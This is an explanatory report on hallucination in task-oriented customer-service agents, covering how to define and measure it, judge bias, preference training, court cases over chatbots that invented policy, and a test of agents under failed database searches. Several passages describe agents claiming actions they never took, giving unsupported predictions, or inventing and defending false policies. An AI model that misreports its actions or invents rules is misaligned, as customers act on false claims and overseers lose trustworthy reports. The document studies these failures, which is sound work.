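# Hallucination in task-oriented dialogue agents: measurement in deployment, causes, and preference training

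## What service agents do, and when their claims count as hallucinations

A task-oriented dialogue agent converses with a customer by text or voice to complete a task for a business, such as tracing an order, changing a booking or paying out a refund. Most current agents run on a large language model, which writes the replies and decides when to call the company's software. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that nothing in their input supports. An agent may cite a refund rule that the company never had, or report a cancellation that never took place. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) lists plausible but incorrect replies among the main difficulties of deployed bots, which can produce them "even when equipped with relevant knowledge".

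Two teams can count hallucinations in the same logs and report rates that differ tenfold if they use different denominators.

### One refund request

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a service agent's work well with a test shop that has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A language model plays the customer. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

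The agent starts with instructions that include the shop's policy, which allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis has to choose. Next the agent looks up the order by calling a tool, a small program that reads the shop's database and sends back a record. The record lists the bottle at $54.04. The exchange would save her only $41.64, so she picks the return, and the agent asks her to confirm. It then passes the order number, the item number and the credit card for the refund to another tool, which changes the database. The order's status becomes "return requested", and the agent writes its reply.

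The agent sees only what its tools return, not the database itself, and Davis sees neither the tool calls nor their results. If the agent had skipped the last tool call and still told her that the return was under way, the conversation would have looked the same to her.

An agent's evidence is everything it could see when it replied: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents it retrieved and the tool results. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of service agents across several domains, uses nearly the same list. The documents usually come from a knowledge base, a searchable collection on the company's rules and products. A database row or a newer policy on the company's website is not evidence if the agent never saw it. When a customer says "Your colleague promised me a full refund," the agent has evidence that the customer reports a promise, but not that anyone made one.

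An agent can complete its task and still hallucinate. Yao and colleagues pass an agent if the database ends in the right state and the replies contain the required facts, in this case the two dollar amounts. An agent could meet both conditions and also invent a delivery date for the money, so a high success rate on such a test doesn't show how often agents hallucinate.

### Support and truth

In this report, a hallucination is a claim to the customer that the evidence contradicts or does not support, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the shop's policy document gives customers 30 days to return an item, but the shop cut this to 14 days last week and nobody updated the document. An agent that tells a customer 30 days is wrong, but it is not hallucinating, because the document supports the claim. If nothing in the evidence states how long refunds take, an agent that gives a refund time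 is hallucinating, even if the time happens to be correct.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence supports it** | "The bottle cost $54.04", read from the order record | "You have 30 days to return it", copied faithfully from the outdated policy |
| **The evidence does not support it** | "Your refund will arrive within five days", a guess that comes right | "Your refund will arrive within five days", when it takes two weeks |

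Both claims in the bottom row are hallucinations, including the one that happens to be true. The outdated 30-day rule is not a hallucination, although it misleads the customer just as badly. The remedy is to fix the document, since training the model would not help.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria down formally. Let *a* be an answer, *R* the reference material and *c* any single claim in the answer. A value of 1 marks a hallucination:

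$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if some } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if some } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

The symbol ⊨ means "provides sufficient evidence for". The faithfulness criterion flags anything that *R* does not support. The factual criterion flags claims that contradict *R* and specific claims that are wrong. The lucky guess scores 1 on the faithfulness criterion and 0 on the factual criterion, and the outdated policy scores the reverse.

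Faithfulness is a better standard than factual accuracy for service agents because an auditor can use the log to check whether the evidence supported a claim, but would need to know the whole business to check whether the claim was true. Measuring faithfulness also separates the agent's errors from errors in the knowledge base. However, an agent with a low hallucination rate may still give customers false information.

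*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sorts claims into true, false and unknown, relative to a stated "reference world", and counts only the false ones as hallucinations. Under this definition, the five-day refund claim could be classed as unknown and so not count as a hallucination. The framework also includes a conflict policy, which sets which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Service agents need such a policy. If a help article offers refunds within 30 days and the refund tool returns "not eligible", a reply can agree with one and contradict the other. Whether that reply is a hallucination depends on how the sources are ranked, and somebody has to write that ranking down beforehand.

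### Contradiction, invention and actions that never happened

Some hallucinations contradict the evidence, as when the agent promises $64 but the record shows $54.04. The research literature calls these "intrinsic". Others, called "extrinsic", add something the evidence can't verify, like the five-day refund. Intrinsic hallucinations are easier to catch because the conflicting line is in the log. To catch an extrinsic one, a checker has to read all of the evidence and find no support for the claim.

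Service agents can also report an action that they never carried out. When an agent says "I've issued your refund," the log of tool calls shows whether it did. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with business software, has one label for claiming an action absent from the log and another for claiming to have completed a task despite evidence that it failed, such as a tool error. These false claims should have their own count because a customer who believes the refund is on its way stops asking for it.

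A refund test in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) shows how fine the distinction between supported and unsupported claims can be. A customer asked an agent running on GPT-5.5 to reclassify a return as a defective item so that it could be refunded. The agent replied that it had no tool to do this, and that it could not honestly say the refund had gone through, because the system had blocked it. Those statements were accurate, but the agent also told the customer that once someone corrected the eligibility flag, the refund "should be issued" to the original card. The tool had twice returned that the order was not eligible, and nothing showed that a new flag would change the outcome.

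That paper labels the reply a deception. The definition used here does not consider intent, so it treats the reply as a correct report of the agent's actions plus an unsupported prediction. The word "should" softens the prediction, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true". But a customer would still act on the prediction, so it seems right to count it as a hallucination, separately from a false "I've refunded you".

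Other studies count more than unsupported claims as hallucinations. The judging instructions in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) also include replies that are only weakly related to the customer's request or that conflict with the company's real workflows. A vague but accurate reply could therefore count as a hallucination, so rates from such a study are not directly comparable with rates of unsupported claims.

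### How older systems counted

Before large language models, a dialogue system typically passed a list of facts to a text generator, which had only to put them into words. Each fact filled a slot, such as a name, a price or an area. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, scored sentences about San Francisco restaurants and hotels with the slot error rate:

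$$\text{ERR} = \frac{p + q}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of slots the sentence should express, *p* the number it leaves out and *q* the number it adds unnecessarily. If a refund message should give the item, the amount and the card, but omits the card and adds an arrival date, its slot error rate is (1 + 1)/3, or 67%. Only the arrival date would count as a hallucination as this report uses the term, because an omission is not a claim. Later work such as *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports added, missing and wrong-valued slots separately, so readers can distinguish invented content from omissions.

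The method relies on exact matching, and Wen and colleagues note that it cannot handle yes-or-no slots, such as whether a restaurant allows children. A bigger obstacle is that modern agents are not given a list of slots. The model chooses what to say during the conversation, so there is no *N* to divide by.

### Units and denominators

Another denominator has to replace *N*, and the choice greatly affects the result. Suppose an agent speaks 10 times in each of 1,000 conversations, and 200 of those 10,000 turns, or 2%, contain a hallucination. If each of the 200 turns falls in a different conversation, 20% of conversations contain a hallucination. If they instead make up every agent turn in 20 conversations, the rate is 2% of conversations. If each turn independently had a 2% chance of containing a hallucination, about 18% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one.

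All of these figures are correct. The conversation rate is closer to what customers experience, because a customer goes through a whole conversation. An engineer looking for the faulty step will prefer the turn rate. Readers can't interpret "a 2% hallucination rate" if the report omits the unit.

Errors can also be counted by claim, which is a smaller unit still. *FECT* (2025), a study of AI-written statements about contact-centre calls, splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four claims: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. If only the last claim is wrong, the error rate is 25% by claim and 100% by sentence. If every turn had four claims and each bad turn had one error, the 200 errors above would be 0.5% of claims.

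Many turns also contain nothing to check. "Could you give me your order number?" makes no factual claim, and counting such turns lowers the measured hallucination rate. If half of the 10,000 turns held no factual content, the same 200 errors would be 4% of the remaining turns rather than 2% of all turns. *TEA-Bench* (2026), which tests emotional-support agents, first identifies the turns that contain advice or facts that depend on the concrete situation. It then splits those turns into minimal units and compares each unit with the user's statements and the tool results.

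### Judges

Companies and researchers mostly use a judge, either a language model or a person, to label each reply as supported or unsupported. A model judge bases its label on the reply, some evidence and a written criterion.

The wording of the criterion can change how many answers a model judge wrongly flags. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers to general-knowledge questions and had seven model judges label the same answers. Two of the human labelers had a kappa of 0.81 on a shared subset of 300 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). When judging 300 answers from one model with a faithfulness-style instruction, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 answers and missed one bad one. With an instruction to flag only contradictions and false specifics, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 27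 wrong flags to 17.

Many of those 110 flags may be correct if the criterion is whether the evidence supports the claim, because the study counts them as errors only under the factual criterion. An evaluation of a service agent therefore needs to state its criterion and give the judge the same evidence that the agent had. If a tool result is missing from the judge's input, a supported refund amount looks invented.

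Even a good judge distorts a low rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out by how much. Rewritten for errors rather than correct answers, their formula gives the share of turns that the judge flags:

$$f = h\,q_0 + (1-h)(1-q_1)$$

In this equation, *h* is the true hallucination rate, *q*₀ is the chance that the judge flags a bad turn, and *q*₁ is the chance that it clears a good one. If the true rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of bad turns and clears 95% of good ones, it flags 6.7% of turns, more than three times the true rate. Out of 10,000 turns, it flags 670, and 490 of these are fine.

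The distortion is reversible. People label a sample of the judge's decisions, estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from it, and solve for the true rate:

$$h = \frac{f - (1-q_1)}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With the numbers above, this returns 2%. The correction can fail when comparing two models, including the same model before and after training. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's accuracy can differ sharply between the models it grades. On biology exam questions, one judge's quality score (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, where 0 is no better than chance) was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Using one correction for both models could favour the wrong one with apparent confidence. Training changes how a model phrases things, so a careful team checks its judge against human labels both before and after training.

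### When errors are rare

If a team checks 300 turns and finds no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean turns in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, zero errors in *n* independent trials still allow a rate of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and gave it for samples above 30. For an agent that produces a million turns a month, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 turns with hallucinations. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 turns with no hallucinations.

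The textbook error bar doesn't work here because it has zero width when there are no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends several methods, including the Wilson interval, a range for the true rate that stays between 0 and 100% and keeps a sensible width when errors are few. For 2 bad turns in 100, the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0%, while the textbook formula gives −0.7% to 4.7%.

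Both methods assume independent trials, but turns from one conversation are not independent. An agent that misreads an order in its second turn may repeat the mistake for the rest of the conversation. So 300 turns from 30 conversations carry less information than 300 turns from 300 conversations.

Chance also affects results because the same request can produce a different reply each time. In the τ-bench shop, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed about 61% of tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight of eight attempts. One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that a fix worked. This is a problem for any repair rate, the share of previously failed cases that a changed system now handles acceptably.

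### Three ways to train the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example replies. Each example pairs a context (such as a policy, an order record and a customer's question) with a reply that someone considers good. Training raises the probability of each successive word of that reply. The model gets no examples of what to avoid.

Preference training adds those. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same context, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Here is an invented pair about a refund rule.

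| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Context** | The policy allows refunds on unopened items within 30 days of delivery and none on opened items. The order record shows headphones, delivered 12 days ago. The customer has opened the box and wants a refund. |
| **Chosen reply** | "I'm sorry, but we can't refund headphones once the box is open, even within the 30 days." |
| **Rejected reply** | "You're within the 30 days, so we can refund opened headphones, minus a 15% restocking fee." |

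The rejected reply contradicts the policy and invents a fee. The two replies are about equally long and polite, so the main thing left to learn from them is the rule. Targeted preference training builds all its pairs around one identified kind of error like this.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most common way to use such pairs in the cases that follow. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate scoring model. For one pair, the loss that training tries to lower is:

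$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^{+}) - r(y^{-})\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

- *y*⁺ is the chosen reply and *y*⁻ the rejected one.
- *P*_new(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply *y* in the pair's context.
- *P*_ref(*y*) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same reply. The reference model is a frozen copy from before preference training, usually the model that came out of SFT.
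- *r*(*y*) is the log-ratio of reply *y*, the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
- σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number *z* into a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back.

The log-ratio is positive if the reply is more likely under the new model than under the old, and negative if it is less likely. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the chosen log-ratio to 2 and lowers the rejected one to −3. The bracket is then 2 − (−3) = 5. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives 0.5, whose sigmoid is 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

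The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. A chosen log-ratio of −1 and a rejected one of −6 also give 0.47, even though the chosen reply has become less likely than before training. The lost probability has gone to some third reply that appears in no pair. DPO can therefore lower its loss without making the chosen reply more common, which is a reason to test the trained model on new conversations as well as held-out pairs.

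OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization* recommends running SFT on the chosen replies first, then DPO. It describes a high β as conservative and a low β as aggressive. DPO also requires a way to decide which reply is the chosen one. Zhang has the model grade its own answers from its internal knowledge, and tested this on tasks such as writing biographies. This method would not work for the headphones case, because the grader needs the shop's refund policy, which a model does not learn from general training.

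GRPO (group relative policy optimization) needs no pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. The model writes a group of replies to one context, and a scorer scores each reply. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the adjusted scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training makes the first two replies more likely and the others less likely. When all four score the same, no reply beats the average and the model learns nothing from the group. In mathematics, the scorer can compare an answer with a known solution. A service agent's replies often have no known solution, so the scorer may be another judge, and the model will then learn the judge's mistakes along with the company's rules.

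## Air Canada and Cursor: chatbots that invented company policy

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the fullest public record of a chatbot misstating a company's rules. The case was a dispute over two plane tickets before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

### A refund after the flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the airline's site, where the policy excluded requests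 made after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the fare would be about C$380 each way. The record does not show whether they discussed late requests. Moffatt then paid full price, C$794.98 out and C$845.38 back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails for weeks. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative conceded that the reply contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

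The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found for Moffatt on every point.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers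 should trust that page over the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but this defence failed because it never gave the tribunal those terms.

Damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two C$380 fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Rivers put this at C$650.88, and interest and tribunal fees brought the award to C$812.02. (The decision contains two C$10 slips in addition, both to Moffatt's cost. Its itemised prices give damages of C$670.88.)

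### An unknown kind of chatbot

The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot hallucinated. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers described it only in general terms, as an automated system that responds to a person's prompts. People in the industry still often cite the case as a hallucination. For example, *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the head of a security company who lists it among the headlines about "hallucinating AI chatbots".

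Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older kind that picks from answers staff wrote beforehand. If so, the 90-day sentence could have been a drafting mistake or a leftover from an earlier policy, which the chatbot simply repeated. The error would then be in the company's documents and would not be a hallucination. If a language model composed the sentence with the bereavement page among its evidence, it contradicted that evidence and did hallucinate. The airline's plan to "update the chatbot" is consistent with both explanations.

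None of this affected the outcome, because the tribunal considered whether the airline had taken reasonable care, not how the error arose. *Moffatt* is therefore good evidence about liability for a chatbot's mistakes but not about language models.

### Cursor's one-device rule

The Cursor case is a better example of a hallucination. Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2025 some customers found that the software logged them out when they switched between computers. When they asked support, a bot replied with an email signed "Sam" that cited a new login policy, which did not exist. Goldman reports that the bot told them the logouts were "expected behavior" under this policy, and eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

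A customer described the logouts and the support reply on Hacker News and Reddit, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder, answered on Reddit, "We have no such policy" (quoted in NDTV's *AI Gone Wild*). He said customers could use Cursor on several machines and blamed "a front-line AI support bot" for the reply. He also said the company was investigating whether a recent change to how it secured login sessions had caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that Truell attributed the episode to AI hallucination and a session-management bug.

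The rule did not exist, so probably no accurate document could have supported the claim, but nobody outside the company has seen the bot's instructions or the documents it could search. One guess is that those documents included a note about the session change, which would explain why the email mentioned security.

The invented rule made a bug look like company policy. Customers who believed the logouts were deliberate had good reason to leave rather than report a bug. It is unknown how many left, as Anysphere published no figure and did not respond to Goldman.

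Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling customers that Sam was a bot. From 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are communicating with an AI (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*).

### Rulings since Moffatt

A German case from 2026 closely resembles *Moffatt* and has a much better technical record. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm issued its judgment on 12 May 2026, and Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published it in full. The defendant, Aesthetify, is a cosmetic clinic run by two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the clinic's website chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said they were. In answer to two follow-up questions, it called them specialists in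 "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments", and each time it offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the titles in the two later answers do not exist in Germany.

Both sides agreed that the clinic's website had never described the two directors as specialists. The clinic added that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the website's texts and its list of common questions. If that is right, nothing in the chatbot's evidence supported the titles, and they were hallucinations in the strict sense. The site had at some point advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic, so the model may have transferred a colleague's title to the directors.

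The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could have foreseen the answers, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. The court rejected all three arguments. It regarded the chatbot as a technical tool the clinic used to communicate with patients, and found that the clinic had enough control over it. After the association's warning letter, the clinic had added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from replies. The court reasoned that the clinic could have made these changes before launch, since it made them so easily afterwards. The judges also doubted that customers distrust chatbots, since many people think machines err less than humans do. They did not decide what would happen if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

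The clinic must not repeat the claims and faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation. It must also pay €260 towards the association's costs. The ruling could still be overturned, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as "not final" as of June 2026.

Sixteen days after Hamm, a Munich court extended similar reasoning from service chatbots to AI search summaries. In LG München I (2026), two related publishing companies objected that the AI summaries above Google's search results linked them to subscription scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protections for companies that host or index other people's material. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is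 to Blame?* that the court also rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves", which is close to Air Canada's argument about the linked page. The order is an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

A Chinese court, by contrast, found an AI company not liable for false information its app gave a user. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (Song and Wang, 2026) describes the case, which the Hangzhou Internet Court announced in December 2025. A Mr Liang had asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, the app still replied that the information was correct and offered him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that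 an AI cannot make a legally binding promise, that the company had not used the app to make one, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on the offer. It also found that the company was not at fault, because it had displayed clear warnings and taken the usual technical measures to improve accuracy, and that Liang had not proved any loss. In Song Duoyun and Wu Yongan's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a judge of the court argued that liability without fault could discourage innovation while the technology is young.

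The Hangzhou and Hamm rulings conflict less than they seem to. The app in Liang's case takes questions on any subject, and the court thought it technically unrealistic to expect the company to check every answer. A clinic's chatbot answers questions about one clinic, and its owner can predict that patients will ask about the doctors' qualifications. A business whose website agent discusses the business's own refunds is in the same position as the clinic. The plaintiffs also sought different remedies. Liang wanted money for a loss, while the association in Hamm mainly wanted the claims to stop.

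Regulators and legislators have mostly sided with the customer. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance that holds a business as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The law firm Knights notes that the CMA's new direct enforcement powers extend to what AI agents do. In 2025 California passed AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

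DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no decided American case like *Moffatt* as of June 2026. It reads the Canadian and German decisions as a possible move towards strict liability, under which a company is liable for its chatbot's statements even if it took care. Strict liability would go further than *Moffatt*, where Rivers found the airline careless. He did not say how much testing would have been enough, so a company with thorough test records might still have a defence in a similar claim. The question remains open, and in October 2026 Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha's *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* still approached it through *Moffatt*.

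### Why incidents do not give a rate

These cases prove that chatbots misinform customers and that it can cost the company money. They can't show how often it happens. For an error to become a public incident, a customer has to receive a false claim, discover that it is false, and care enough to complain. Then a court, a journalist or a forum has to take it up. Roughly:

$$I = C \times h \times s$$

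Here *I* is the number of public incidents, *C* the number of conversations, *h* the share of conversations that contain a hallucination, and *s* the share of those that become public. Outsiders can see only *I*. If 1% of conversations with hallucinations become public, an agent that hallucinates in 0.1% of a million conversations produces ten incidents, the same number as an agent that hallucinates in 10% of ten thousand, a rate a hundred times higher.

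*s* isn't constant either, because some errors are much easier to discover than others. Moffatt found out about the airline's real rule because the chatbot had promised money and the airline then refused to pay it. If the chatbot had wrongly denied that any reduced fare existed, Moffatt might have paid full price and never known. Nobody has a reason to complain about a lucky guess. Cursor's error surfaced quickly because the logouts affected people who write software and discuss it on public forums. Collections of incidents will therefore tend to overrepresent false promises relative to false refusals.

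Records of such cases usually don't even show how many people received the same false claim. If the Air Canada chatbot's claim about the 90-day deadline was a prewritten answer, every customer who asked the same question before someone changed it may have read it, but the tribunal's record includes only one of them.

Collecting more incidents does not reveal how often chatbots hallucinate. ChatSee, a vendor, assembled over 10,000 AI incidents in 2026, and under 10% of them were related to hallucination. That percentage is a share of the failures collected from a mixture of systems, and it can't be read as a hallucination rate because successful conversations are not counted. If 900 of 10,000 collected failures were hallucinations, the share would be 9% whether the systems had held one million conversations or one billion. Adding another 10,000 failures of other kinds, such as outages or privacy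 leaks, would lower the share to 4.5% without making any agent more accurate.

Measuring how often a chatbot hallucinates requires a sample of conversations selected regardless of complaints, and a judge who labels the good replies as well as the bad. Companies have the logs needed to do this, but the public does not.

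## A controlled test: what agents say when the database fails

Researchers without access to a company's logs can measure hallucination by making an agent's tools fail on purpose. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) tested agents on searches for restaurants, hotels, trains and similar services, replacing the database's response with an empty, irrelevant or failed one. With no special instructions, the agents hallucinated after about 41% of these searches on one set of dialogues and 28% on another. The best of three prompts lowered these rates to about 20% and 16%.

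### Two datasets, four database results, three prompts

The customers' requests came from two public datasets. MultiWOZ has over 10,000 conversations between pairs of crowd-workers, one playing the customer and the other the agent. Zang, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) explain in *MultiWOZ 2.2* that the worker playing the agent saw the matching database entries and wrote each reply from them. The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) has over 20,000 conversations in 20 domains, including banking, events and travel. According to *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026), each SGD service comes with a description in ordinary language, so a model can handle services it wasn't trained on.

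The team took the customer's first message from each test dialogue and paired it with one of four database results.

| Condition | What the database returns | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | A valid result | Answer from it |
| **Empty result** | No matches | Say so and offer to relax the search |
| **Wrong domain** | Records of another kind, such as a hotel for a restaurant search | Notice the mismatch and check with the customer |
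| **API error** | A timeout or server failure | Apologise and ask the customer to try again |

An empty result and an API error call for different replies. After a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether a matching restaurant exists, so "There are no Spanish restaurants" would also be unsupported.

Each condition had 100 dialogues, which makes 400 requests per dataset. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered all of them: DeepSeek-R1, Gemma-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5. The team used versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small and well behind the best current models. Each model worked under three system prompts:

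- **Naive** passes on the database result without any instruction about failures.
- **Inform** tells the model not to hallucinate and to acknowledge failures honestly.
- **Guided-Retry** gives a procedure for each database status and forbids invented venue names, booking references and confirmation details.

A program searched each reply using regular expressions (text patterns) and counted it as a hallucination if the patterns picked out a result that the database had not returned.

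### Results by type of failure

The table gives the percentage of replies that contain a hallucination, averaged over the six models. The Inform figures come from the conference poster by Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues.

| Database result | MultiWOZ: Naive | Inform | Guided-Retry | SGD: Naive | Inform | Guided-Retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 34.3 | 28 | 26.3 | 23.0 | 13 | 18.0 |
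| Wrong domain | 47.8 | 30 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 23 | 17.0 |
| API error | 39.7 | 25 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 20 | 14.0 |

The paper calls wrong-domain results the hardest case, which is true under Naive and Inform, but under Guided-Retry the most errors occur after empty results on both datasets. On MultiWOZ, Guided-Retry removed 64% of the hallucinations after API errors and 56% of those after wrong-domain results, but only 23% of those after empty results. On SGD, it did worse than the simpler Inform prompt after empty results, possibly because a good reply to an empty result offers a wider search, and a model making that offer may also name restaurants that no search returned.

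The paper's headline figures are lower than those in the table. It reports a fall from 30.5% to 15.3% on MultiWOZ and describes these as shares of failure turns. But the three Naive rates average 40.6%, and the three Guided-Retry rates average 20.4%. The Naive average is 30.5% only if the clean condition, where the rate is zero, is included as a fourth. The relative improvement is 50% either way.

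Guided-Retry's effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 improved most on MultiWOZ, where its hallucination rate fell from 37.8% of all 400 requests to 5.8%. Phi-3's rate fell only from 44.5% to 35.2%, and on SGD it rose from 32.2% to 37.0%. Since a quarter of the requests had a working database, 37.0% of all requests means Phi-3 hallucinated after about half of the failed searches. The team reports that Guided-Retry's effect was significant at p < 0.001 for every model on both datasets. This can't be right for Gemma-2's hallucination rate on SGD, which fell from 7.2% to 5.8%, because the smallest p-value their test could give for that difference of six replies is about 0.03.

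Nine people also checked 60 replies for false commitments, meaning claims of a booking, a confirmation or a specific result that the database had not returned. They agreed well (kappa 0.77) and found four under Naive, two under Inform and none under Guided-Retry. The automatic count ranked the prompts in the same order, but the rates differ. The raters found no false commitments after empty results, where the patterns had flagged between 13% and 34% of replies. The patterns may flag some harmless replies or catch inventions that the raters were not asked about. The raters did not label replies for the hallucination measure, so the ranking of the prompts is more reliable than the percentages.

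### One restaurant search under each prompt

Suppose a customer asks for a moderately priced Middle Eastern restaurant in the east of the city, and the search returns Ashby House, a moderately priced hotel in the same area. The example is invented, but the rates below are from the study's test of wrong-domain results on MultiWOZ.

In the Naive condition, the model gets the request and the hotel's record, but no advice. It may reply, "Ashby House is a moderately priced Middle Eastern restaurant in the east. Shall I book a table?" The name, price and area match the record, but Ashby House is a hotel, and the model made up the cuisine. About 48% of Naive replies contained a hallucination.

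Under Inform, the model should respond with something like "I'm sorry, I couldn't find a restaurant like that." To do so, it has to detect that the search failed, but a complete record with the right price and area looks like a successful result. The rate under Inform was 30%.

Under Guided-Retry, the result has the status "wrong_domain", and the prompt tells the model to point this out and ask the customer to confirm. A good reply would be, "That search brought up a hotel. Are you looking for somewhere to eat?" Even with this label, about 21% of replies still contained a hallucination. A live system might not have the label, because software that sends a restaurant search to the hotel database by mistake may not detect the error.

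### Why a plausible result misleads more than an error

An agent has to say something after every search, even if its evidence is missing or wrong. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues suggest that when a search returns an irrelevant record, models often take words from it instead of noticing the mismatch. This fits their results, but they tested each failure type on a separate sample of dialogues, and the patterns they used to detect inventions may catch some kinds better than others.

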